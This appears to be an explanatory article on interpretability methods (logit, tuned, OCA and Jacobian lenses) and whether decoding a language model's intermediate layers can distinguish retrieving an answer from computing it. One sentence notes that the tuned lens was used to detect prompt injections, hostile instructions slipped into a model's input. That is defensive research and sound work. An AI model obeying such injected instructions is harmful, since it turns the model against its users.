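# Telling retrieval from computation by decoding a language model's intermediate layers

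## Looking an answer up and working it out inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the network predicts what comes next by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. Some correct predictions require only a fact stored in the network's weights during training, such as the completion of "The capital of France is", which the model has seen many times. Others seem to require computation. A model could produce the correct answer to 7 × 24 by recalling it or by calculating it, and the output would be 168 either way.

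The difference between looking an answer up and working it out matters for predicting how a model will do on questions nobody has tried. Storing 168 as the answer to 7 × 24 doesn't help a model answer 7 × 26, but a working procedure for multiplication handles both. To tell which a model is doing, researchers have looked inside the network, which builds up its prediction over dozens of successive layers. Methods called lenses turn the unfinished state at any layer into a provisional prediction, and the sequence of these predictions from the first layer to the last is the model's prediction trajectory. Whether a trajectory can show that the model looked an answer up or worked it out depends on what those two phrases mean for such a network.

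### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers usually thousands of entries long. These vectors go through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a model common in early research on factual recall, has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in a prediction of the next token.

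Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between token positions. At each position, an attention head compares the vector there with the vectors at the same and earlier positions, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix information from these positions. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common interpretation is that this block acts as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the vector and each detected pattern adds a stored vector from the second matrix to the output.

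Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to the vector already at that position, so after L layers the vector is a running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out in full. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, it is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the vector for the input token and a_k and m_k are the outputs of attention and the feed-forward block in layer k. This running sum, one for each token position, is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all the later ones unless one of them cancels it.

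To predict the next token, the model normalises the final residual-stream vector at the last position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An intermediate vector has the same length as the final one, so a researcher can also apply the unembedding earlier, say ten layers before the end, and all the lenses build on this idea.

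### What counts as retrieval and what counts as computation

Retrieval means producing an answer from a stored association between that answer and the question, or a close variant of the question. Computation means producing an answer by forming intermediate quantities and using them, in a way that carries over to unseen inputs. Retrieval is broader than recitation, since a model that can name the capital of France under a dozen phrasings is still retrieving. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide to evaluation, reserves the word "memorization" for reproducing a token sequence almost exactly, which typically works only while the wording stays nearly the same, and warns against calling every correct recall memorization.

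Three signs help tell lookup from computation in practice. One is whether the model forms intermediate quantities and uses them to get the answer. A person multiplying 7 by 24 might get 140 and 28 on the way to 168. A model that multiplies the same way should have something equivalent to 140 and 28 in its residual stream at some layer, and changing either should change the answer.

Another way to tell retrieval from computation is to check whether a model's ability carries over to inputs absent from its training data. High scores alone don't show that it does. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites 2023 work by Dziri and colleagues, in which good performance on multi-step tasks could hide pattern matching that broke down under systematic changes to the problems. It also cites Berglund and colleagues, who found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", as one would expect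 of a one-way association. In practice, it is hard to know which inputs are new to a model, because training sets are enormous and test questions or their answers turn up in them, a problem called contamination.

The remaining way to tell retrieval from computation is to edit the question so that its meaning changes and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this test to school mathematics problems. A model that has memorised a problem and its solution should still give the old answer after a small change to the problem, while a model that is reasoning should change its answer. Paraphrasing the question gives the converse test, since a reasoned answer should survive rewording and a memorised one may not. This second test is weaker because well-learned facts also survive rewording.

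These marks can conflict. Changing "France" to "Japan" in the question about capitals correctly changes the answer from Paris to Tokyo, but the model has only switched from one stored fact to another. A meaning-changing edit is informative when the edited question is unlikely to have a stored answer, which is not the case for common facts. A model can also form the right intermediate quantities but make a mistake at the last step, so that it gets the edited problem wrong even though it was computing. Some rules apply to endless unseen inputs without any meaningful intermediate result. For example, seven times any whole number ending in 4 ends in 8, and a model that has learned this can give, in a single step, the last digit of a product it has never seen.

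Answers that mix retrieval and computation are probably more common than pure cases of either. Someone who works out 7 × 24 by adding 140 and 28 has most likely remembered that 7 × 4 is 28. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) makes the same point about models, whose new inferences may rest on rules and basic facts memorised in training. The paper sorts directions in a model's weights by how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move along them, and finds that the flatter directions, on average, serve memorised text. Removing those directions suppressed recitation but also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts, which suggests that all three draw on overlapping parts of the network. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reviews research showing a different kind of mixture, in which models applied a memorised solution template to elementary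 problems and did markedly worse after minor changes. Such a model may well produce intermediate results, but its method fails once the problem stops fitting the template. Since a single label for a whole answer would often be wrong, it makes sense to ask which steps the model retrieved.

### Three questions under the definitions

Completing "The capital of France is" requires a one-step fact. The model has no intermediate result to compute, and it can't derive Paris from the word "France", so a correct answer is retrieval by definition. Questions of this sort are a useful baseline because their trajectories show what retrieval can look like.

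Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the two-hop example "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The natural way to answer goes through an unstated middle term, "spider", which researchers call the bridge entity. Each hop is a retrieval (web-spinner to spider, spider to eight), but joining them is computation, because the model forms the bridge and then uses it. A model could also skip the bridge, because "legs" and "webs" often occur near "eight" in text about spiders, and a direct association between them would give the right answer. One test is to replace "spins webs" with "makes honey", which should change the answer to six. Replacing "legs" with "eyes" would not be a useful test, since most spiders also have eight eyes. Stronger evidence comes from pairs of well-known facts that nobody is likely to have combined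 in print.

A language model can reach 168 for 7 × 24 in at least three ways. It may have memorized the product. It may add the partial products, 140 and 28. Or it may combine a rough estimate ("somewhere near 170") with the rule about last digits, and reach 168 without forming 140 or 28. Only the second method resembles what schools teach, but the third also forms intermediate quantities and extends to products the model has not seen. Researchers looking for intermediates in arithmetic therefore have to allow for ones that don't appear in the textbook method.

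### How a stored fact reaches the output

Retrieval has several stages. The standard account of them goes back to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used only prompts that the model completed correctly. They blocked the last position's attention to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the predicted answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered this probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers.

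From these and related experiments, they inferred three steps. In the early layers, the vector at the subject's last token accumulates facts about the subject, mainly through the feed-forward blocks. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract from the subject's vector the attribute that fits the relation. The team found this pattern in about 70% of predictions.

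The enrichment at the subject is indiscriminate because a vector at one position depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the vector at "Jordan" cannot reflect that the question is about sport. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* says that the model looks up "basketball" at that token along with other things, including "Chicago", and retrieves the relevant part later. Geva and colleagues measured this enrichment by projecting the subject's vector onto the vocabulary in the later layers. Close to half of the fifty top-scoring tokens were words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject.

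Later work supports the general outline but complicates the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT and Llama models but found that early attention layers contribute more in Qwen-based models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, object that "retrieval" has no clear mechanistic definition. For each of 2,000 facts per model, they searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject's vectors for the model to answer correctly. Counting the input embedding as a layer, these sets averaged 5.91 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B. In more than 80% of cases, a different, deeper set of layers also worked.

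Recalling even a one-step fact takes a model several necessary steps. A half-processed vector for Angela Merkel, from which the model cannot yet produce "German", is an intermediate state, but finding one is not evidence of computation. "Spider" is different because it answers a question of its own, and the model could have used that answer to say something else about spiders.

### Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

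This research often uses two tools, probes and lenses. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. If a probe can tell from the vector at layer 15 whether the animal in question is a spider or an ant, the vector contains that information in a recoverable form, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe's result can mislead: the probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property, later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may be powerful enough to work out the property by itself. A large enough probe, given vectors that encode 7 and 24, could learn to multiply them, and its success would not be evidence that the model had. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much accuracy it keeps. A lens needs no labelled examples of the property, but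 finding information with a lens also doesn't show that the model uses it.

Activation patching addresses the gap by changing the model's internal vectors during a run. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another prompt, and let the model finish the pass. If M is a measure such as the logit of the correct answer, the effect of the patch is M without the patch minus M with it.

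In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched vectors from a donor prompt into prompts such as "The capital of France is", where the donor might be the same question about Japan. Across eight families of prompts and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, replacing the vector at the country's token (or its equivalent in the other families) in the early layers switched the answer to the donor's in 90 to 100% of cases. Replacing the vector at the last position in those layers did so in only about 2.4% of cases. Late in the network the pattern reversed. At the last position, changing the relation, such as asking for the language of France instead of its capital, took effect 10 to 16 layers earlier than changing the country. The country's identity is therefore in the network from the start, but it begins to control the output at the last position only about 60 to 90% of the way through,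 depending on the model, so even a plain lookup can settle late.

Patching can also miss a dependence, because networks have backup routes, such as the alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found. An answer that stays the same after a patch may still have depended on the patched vector in the ordinary run.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the clearest demonstration that what can be decoded from a model's layers may differ from what the model uses. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages in, for instance, Spanish, a lens showed the word "Spanish" at intermediate layers whatever the task. The researchers then swapped the internal vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez.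 But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the decoded word affected only some of the tasks in which it appeared. The model also broke lines of text at about the right width while the same lens showed no number, so it was using a count that the lens could not read.

### Silent steps and written steps

Everything so far concerns a single forward pass, but a model can also reason across passes, because it appends each token it generates to its input and runs again. If it writes "7 × 20 = 140", attention in every later pass can use the 140. Written reasoning can continue for thousands of tokens, while the steps within one pass have to fit into the available layers, and the residual stream has to hold each intermediate result.

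Models can nevertheless do substantial computation without writing it down. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, frontier models can do two to three steps of arithmetic in one pass, and Claude Opus 4.5 completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 without writing any intermediate steps. But when a model writes no reasoning, a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model computed it or recalled it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports such answers on a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and notes that they could reflect either silent reasoning or exposure to the test questions during training.

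A prediction trajectory covers one forward pass at one token position, so a long written solution contains thousands of them. The trajectory at the final answer may be the least informative, because the model may have already written the answer, 168, a line earlier and only have to copy it. We could learn something new from a trajectory only when the model answers immediately, without writing out steps.

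Decoding the intermediate layers could separate retrieval from computation if a computed answer is preceded by an intermediate result, such as "spider" before "8" or 140 and 28 before 168, and a retrieved answer is preceded by nothing meaningful. The intermediate result must also contribute to the answer, because a word associated with the question can appear without being used. For example, "Chicago" is present at the name of Michael Jordan even when the question is about sport. "Spider" would therefore count as a step only if it appeared before "8" and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer to "6".

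## How the logit lens and the tuned lens read intermediate layers

To check whether "spider" comes before "8" inside a model, researchers need to decode an intermediate layer's residual-stream vector into words. The logit lens decodes the vector as if it came from the final layer, and needs no training. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a small map fitted to the model. Its readings make much more sense at intermediate layers, but the map can supply an answer that the model has not reached yet, which is a serious fault for telling retrieval from computation.

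### Skipping the remaining layers

Write u_k for everything that layer k adds at the last position, attention and feed-forward output together. A model with L layers then computes its logits as

logits = U · Norm(h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + u_(ℓ+2) + … + u_L)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Norm is the final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and U is the unembedding. The equation is exact for any ℓ, because it only divides the running sum into what is already there and what is still to come. The logit lens sets everything still to come to zero:

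LogitLens(h_ℓ) = U · Norm(h_ℓ)

The logit lens, applied after layer 10 of a 32-layer model, gives the prediction the model would make if the other 22 layers added nothing. Applied after the last layer, it gives the model's real prediction because it skips no layers.

This is a drastic simplification, because each u_k depends on the state that arrives at layer k, and the skipped terms contain everything the model has not yet retrieved or computed. The result is a fair reading of layer ℓ only if the layers share coordinates, so that the direction for "Paris" is the same at layer ℓ as at the output. The later updates must also average roughly zero across inputs, or the lens leaves out a constant that the model relies on. Finally, the vector must already represent the next token, although it began as the embedding of the current one.

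### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

The logit lens and its name come from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. A paper on BERT had described nearly the same technique a few months earlier. The post applied the lens to a 48-layer version of GPT-2, using text such as the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes a word of about the right kind. By the middle of the network the guess was usually sensible, and the later layers refined it. After "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and then ended on a comma, but the next word in the abstract is "billion".

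nostalgebraist had expected early layers to resemble the input and late ones the output, with a gradual change in between. Instead, after a single layer the decoded distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. Readers of the post pointed out that the measure behind this comparison could mislead, and new plots showed a smaller jump. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so the model had kept some trace of it.

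An answer that appears only in late layers may still have been easy to produce. For example, one passage contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". The obvious next word is "plasma", which the model only has to copy, but the lens showed it only in the very last layers.

As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate its vector at every layer and still compute the same function, and a lens with no training would then return noise. Two features of ordinary transformers make such rotations unlikely. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless a layer has learned to change them. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

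*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of such gradual refinement in Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer model. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed in a direction that reduces prediction error. Removing any single layer except the first hardly hurt the model's predictions. But these results are averages over ordinary text, in which many tokens are easy to predict, so they don't rule out a decisive step at one layer when the model answers a two-hop question.

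### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works less well on some other models than on GPT-2. On a passage that Belrose and colleagues tried, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B's 32 layers. An extended version of the lens, which keeps the model's last layer and skips only the ones before it, helped somewhat. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. As far as the lens could decode the state at those layers, it still mostly represented the current token rather than the next one.

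The assumption that later updates average to zero also fails. The team averaged the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. If the later layers only adjusted the prediction to suit each input, the two averages would match. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A gap of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens about 16 times less probability than the model does, in a geometric mean weighted by the model's probabilities. For comparison, the final outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

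With a bias this large, part of the change along a trajectory is the same for every input and doesn't reflect new information. Anyone who knew the direction of the bias could predict, on average, how the lens's early-layer predictions differ from the model's final ones.

The layers also do not fully share coordinates. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate any comparison between layers. With those two removed, the covariance of the states (roughly, which coordinates vary and which vary together) still drifts steadily with depth. It often changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the unembedding fits.

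A change of coordinates can hide an answer from the logit lens. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, and the unembedding scores "Paris" by the first coordinate of the state and "Rome" by the second. A finished state for Paris is (1, 0) and one for Rome is (0, 1). Suppose also that an earlier layer holds the same answers rotated by a quarter turn, with Paris at (0, 1) and Rome at (−1, 0). Leaving out normalisation, the logit lens gives the Paris state a score of 0 for Paris and 1 for Rome, and the Rome state a score of −1 for Paris and 0 for Rome. The lens returns "Rome" both times, even though the state fully determines the answer and a later layer only has to rotate the vector back. In the trajectory for a question about France, "Paris" would seem to arrive with that later layer, although the earlier layer already held the answer.

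*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) studied models that take images and sound as well as text. In three of them, including MiniCPM-o 2.6, the logit lens showed almost no sign of the correct answer at any layer, although trained linear probes detected the signal under study with 83 to 99% accuracy. In others, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, the logit lens showed the correct answer in the middle layers, but the answer faded before the output when the input was misleading. Researchers therefore have to check whether the logit lens works on each model.

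If an answer counts as retrieved when nothing meaningful is decoded before it, a lens that can't read the middle layers will make every answer look retrieved. For example, a model could form "spider" at layer 15 in rotated coordinates and use it to produce "8", but the logit lens would show nonsense followed by "8".

### A learned translation between layers

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, repairs the logit lens in two steps. The first replaces the zero with a constant vector b_ℓ, which can stand in for the average of the skipped updates. The second adds a matrix A_ℓ that can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates of layer ℓ to fit those of the last layer:

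TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The tuned lens uses a separate affine map for each layer ℓ, which multiplies by a matrix A_ℓ and adds a constant b_ℓ. If A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, the result is the logit lens. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the matrix as the identity plus a correction. In the Paris example, the right A_ℓ is a quarter turn in the opposite direction, and b_ℓ can be zero.

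Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the lens's prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one. If p(v) is the final probability of token v and q_ℓ(v) is the probability from the lens, the quantity to minimise, averaged over many positions in real text, is

KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q_ℓ(v) )

The training loss is zero only when the lens's distribution matches the model's, and it grows quickly when the lens gives little probability to a token that the model favours. The model's weights stay fixed during training. Each map starts as the identity and is trained for 250 steps of gradient descent, with 262,144 tokens per step, or about 65 million in all. The text comes from the validation portion of the model's training data where that is public, and otherwise mostly from the Pile, a large open collection of text. Training a full set of lenses takes less than an hour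 on a machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens had far less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all the model families the team tested, with up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, with divergence increasing by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. The team used the lens's predictions across layers to estimate how difficult a question is for a model, based on the layer at which the top prediction stops changing. They also used them to detect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions slipped into a model's input.

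The choice of lens can change when an answer seems to appear. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) measured middle-layer decoding accuracy of about 5 to 8% with the logit lens and 30 to 36% with a learned lens. For a completion in which the model had to go from "best" to "worst", the logit lens showed the relevant activity only in layers 9 to 11, while the learned lens showed it starting six layers earlier. The paper's interpretation is that the middle layers compute the abstract relation of opposites in coordinates that the logit lens can't decode, and that the last layers select the word. That may be right, but a learned lens that predicted the last layers' output would also show an earlier start.

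The two lenses also give different results in the earliest layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tuned lens returned mostly very common tokens there, while the logit lens returned mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent. The paper attributes the rare tokens to a failure of the logit lens, since most of the vocabulary is rare and a meaningless reading will usually be a rare token. Common tokens are a more sensible first guess, but a trained lens would also return them if it had almost no useful information from the layer. The paper checked whether the common tokens were a by-product of how the lens was trained and found that its results held up.

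A tuned-lens trajectory can also carry a lot of information that has no bearing on the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses by the original recipe for three models that process images and text. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether there was a blue sphere, and tracked only the scores of "Yes" and "No" through the layers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a simple probe could use these two scores across the layers to estimate how many other objects were in the picture, with an average error of 1.13. With only the final values of the two scores, the error was 1.78, not much better than the baseline of 2. A difference between the trajectories for two questions may therefore have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

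### Testing the tuned lens against the model

The tuned lens's fitted map might rely on features of the state that the model ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changes the lens's output. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions while the model ran and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

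A second test checked whether the lens's output and the model's change in the same way, not just by similar amounts. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the team took the ten directions that most affected the lens's output and replaced the state's content along them with content from another random input. They then compared the shift in the lens's probabilities with the shift in the model's. Agreement rose with depth and was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Intermediate results have to appear well before the output, so one would look for them in some of the layers where the lens is least reliable.

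Readable output is weak evidence on its own. In another experiment, the same team used the lenses to translate weight matrices of a small Pythia model into lists of words, and scored how closely the words in each list were related. For one kind of attention matrix, the average score was 0.116 with the logit lens and 0.167 with the tuned lens. But random matrices also scored 0.116 with the tuned lens. Some of a list's coherence may therefore come from the lens itself, and only a comparison with random vectors can show how much.

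Belrose and colleagues also trust the tuned lens because it is trained only to match the model's output, whereas a probe may be trained on correct answers. They argue that this training does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, compared lenses trained on the correct next-token probabilities with lenses trained on the models' own outputs. They gave six open models long sequences from random processes for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. They found that lenses trained on these probabilities beat the models' own predictions at most layers, but warned that such lenses may bring out mechanisms the model does not use. When they trained the lenses on the models' outputs instead, the readings at early to middle layers were still closer to the correct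 probabilities than the final outputs were. They conclude that the models had a near-optimal prediction partway through their layers and then moved away from it. Another possible explanation is that a lens, because it is a simple map, smooths away some of the noise in the outputs it imitates and so becomes more accurate than they are.

### When the lens does the computing

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which helps keep it from adding knowledge the model lacks but doesn't stop it from predicting answers the model has not yet computed. The lens at layer 10 is trained to match an output that includes everything layers 11 to 32 contribute, and its loss is lower the more of that contribution it can predict.

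A toy model makes the problem concrete. It receives two bits, a and b, and has to output their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Normalisation plays no part in the example. Suppose that after some layer the state holds the bits in two separate coordinates, h = (a, b). Whatever affine map the lens uses, the token "1" leads the token "0" by

s(a, b) = w_1·a + w_2·b + c

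for some numbers w_1, w_2 and c. To give the right answers, the lead has to be positive for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) equals w_1 + w_2 + 2c, and so does s(0, 0) + s(1, 1). The same number would have to be both positive and negative, so no affine map can read the XOR from this state. If all four inputs are equally common, the best the lens can do is give each token 50%. That is a fair reading, since the model has not combined the bits yet.

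Now suppose the next feed-forward block gives each pair of bits a direction of its own. It needs only four units for this, such as one that computes max(0, a + b − 1) and is active only for (1, 1). The state becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) for the pair 00, (0, 1, 0, 0) for 01, (0, 0, 1, 0) for 10 and (0, 0, 0, 1) for 11. An affine map can now get every case right with

s = −k·h_1 + k·h_2 + k·h_3 − k·h_4

where h_1 to h_4 are the four coordinates and a large k makes the prediction as confident as one likes. Those four weights are simply the truth table for XOR. The state records which pair of bits came in, and the lens looks up the answer. If the model's later layers computed AND from the same state (1 only if both bits are 1), the same training procedure would give the lens the table for AND. The state would be identical and the reading would differ, so the reading depends on what the later layers do.

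The causal tests would not detect this. Removing the direction for (1, 1) leaves both the lens and the model unable to distinguish that case, so their outputs change together. A high correlation shows that the lens and the later layers use the same information, but not that the model has already computed an answer from it.

An affine lens can add two numbers itself. Suppose a state holds two numbers x and y as plain magnitudes, and the lens gives each number token t the score 2t(x + y) − t². For any fixed t, this is an affine function of x and y, and the score is highest at t = x + y. With x = 3 and y = 4, the tokens "6", "7" and "8" score 48, 49 and 48. A tuned lens could learn this only if the fixed unembedding had suitable directions for number tokens, so it may never happen in a real model. Still, a correct sum under the tuned lens does not prove that the model has added the numbers by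 that layer.

It is hard to say how much this happens in practice. A map trained on general text has to work for every topic, so it probably learns few answers to rare questions. The risk is greater for common facts, and for a lens trained on the kind of question it will later decode. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more aggressively than the logit lens does. This finding comes from the work that introduced the Jacobian lens, a lens that uses a layer's average effect on the output.

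The spider example shows why one would expect this. When an intermediate layer's state holds "spider", the model's final output is "8", so the tuned lens is trained to decode that state as "8". It would then hide the intermediate step, which is the evidence of computation a researcher hoped to find.

The logit lens is safer in this respect because it uses only the model's own unembedding and has nothing to fit. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that the doubts about trained probes therefore do not apply to it. In that paper, the logit lens was a good guide to where steering works, that is, where adding a vector to the model's state changes its behaviour as intended. However, it measures agreement with only one projection and misses whatever the state holds in other forms.

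A compromise is to train a map with less freedom. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a diagonal lens, which can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't rotate the state. Success with this lens is more convincing than success with a full matrix, because the map has less room to do its own computation. Failure seems to be weaker evidence that the information is missing, since it may still be there in rotated coordinates. The paper, however, calls the diagonal lens the more conservative test and says that a failure to decode something with it is a stronger negative result than a failure with a lens that can rotate.

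A lack of signal in the tuned lens is not conclusive either. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that some attention heads write information that starts to favour the answer only after a later feed-forward block has processed it. Such heads score low with both lenses. In the toy model, a head that brings in the bit b would score low because the lens still gives 50% after the head has written b, even though the answer depends entirely on that head. The paper recommends activation patching to tell such heads from useless ones.

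### Reusing the model's own feed-forward blocks

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a lens that doesn't use a fitted matrix. To read layer ℓ, their optimal constant attention (OCA) lens runs the later layers on the state at the last position, but replaces the output of each later attention block there with a constant vector. They train these constants to bring the result as close as possible to the model's real output. After layer ℓ, the last position therefore receives no information about the particular input from elsewhere in the prompt, and any further processing comes from the model's own feed-forward blocks.

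The tuned lens can also anticipate an answer by learning correlations with information that attention will bring in later, which was part of the motivation for the OCA lens. If questions with a certain wording usually have the answer "Paris", a fitted matrix can learn to favour "Paris" from the wording alone, before attention has brought in the country's name. The OCA lens has much less room to learn such shortcuts. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, it fits at most about 77,000 parameters to read one layer, compared with about 2.6 million for a tuned lens.

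Despite this, it predicted the model's output better. In GPT-2 XL, its KL loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. It also did better at every layer on both causal tests, one for the size of the effects and one for their direction, across several kinds of intervention.

Li and Janson also looked at cases where an intermediate layer classifies text more accurately than the output does, which can happen when the prompt includes wrongly labelled examples. When the task was sorting Wikipedia entries by topic and the examples had wrong labels, the best layer beat the output by 28.8 percentage points with the OCA lens and by 19.2 with the tuned lens. The advantage was larger with the OCA lens on 11 of 15 datasets with wrong labels and on 12 of 15 with correct ones.

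The OCA lens's better predictions do not make it better at revealing intermediate steps. In the XOR model, it can return the right answer as soon as both bits are in the state, one stage earlier than the tuned lens can, because the model's own feed-forward blocks then combine them. Likewise, if "spider" is present at the last position and later feed-forward blocks turn it into "8", the OCA lens will show "8".

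From the layer where the tuned lens first shows the answer, the last position needs nothing more from the rest of the prompt. The logit lens, on models where it works, marks the later layer at which the answer is in the form the output uses. Between these two layers is roughly where the model finishes its work at that position. This work could be a calculation, but a feed-forward block that looked up a stored fact would leave the same gap.

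Each lens rests on assumptions that can fail, and each failure produces its own kind of error:

| Lens | Assumption | Error if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Every layer uses the output's coordinates | The lens misses or misreads an answer that is already present, so computation can look like retrieval |
| Logit lens | Later updates average to zero | The lens favours the same tokens on every input, and the correction of this bias looks like progress towards an answer |
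| Logit lens | The state already concerns the next token | The lens returns the current token |
| Tuned lens | The affine map only translates between coordinates | The lens supplies an answer that the model reaches later, and can hide the intermediate step |
| Tuned lens | An affine map can read everything that matters | Information that a later feed-forward block has yet to combine stays invisible |
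| OCA lens | Later attention adds only a constant at the last position | The answer stays hidden until the missing information arrives from the rest of the prompt |
| OCA lens | Later feed-forward blocks do no essential work | The lens shows an answer that the model has still to look up or compute |

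## The Jacobian lens and unspoken intermediate concepts

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how small changes to a layer's state affect the model's output, and averaged the result over many texts. This method avoids fitting a map to the model's predictions, the training that leads a tuned lens to decode "spider" as "8".

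The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many mental processes at once. The paper makes the narrower claim that models use concepts the J-lens can name when they reason silently, but not when they handle routine tasks such as recalling a single fact. If so, finding such a concept between the question and the answer would point to computation, and finding none might point to retrieval.

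### From a small change to a reading

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position t and, through attention, the final vectors at later positions. If the change is small enough, each shift equals the change multiplied by a fixed matrix, called the Jacobian. Each entry of the matrix is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector responds to one coordinate of the earlier vector. Software computes the Jacobian by backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training.

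The Jacobian differs from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble ordinary training data:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies the state by this matrix and then applies the model's own last steps:

JLens(h_ℓ) = U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. A J-lens needs fairly little data, since ten sequences were enough for it to find intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

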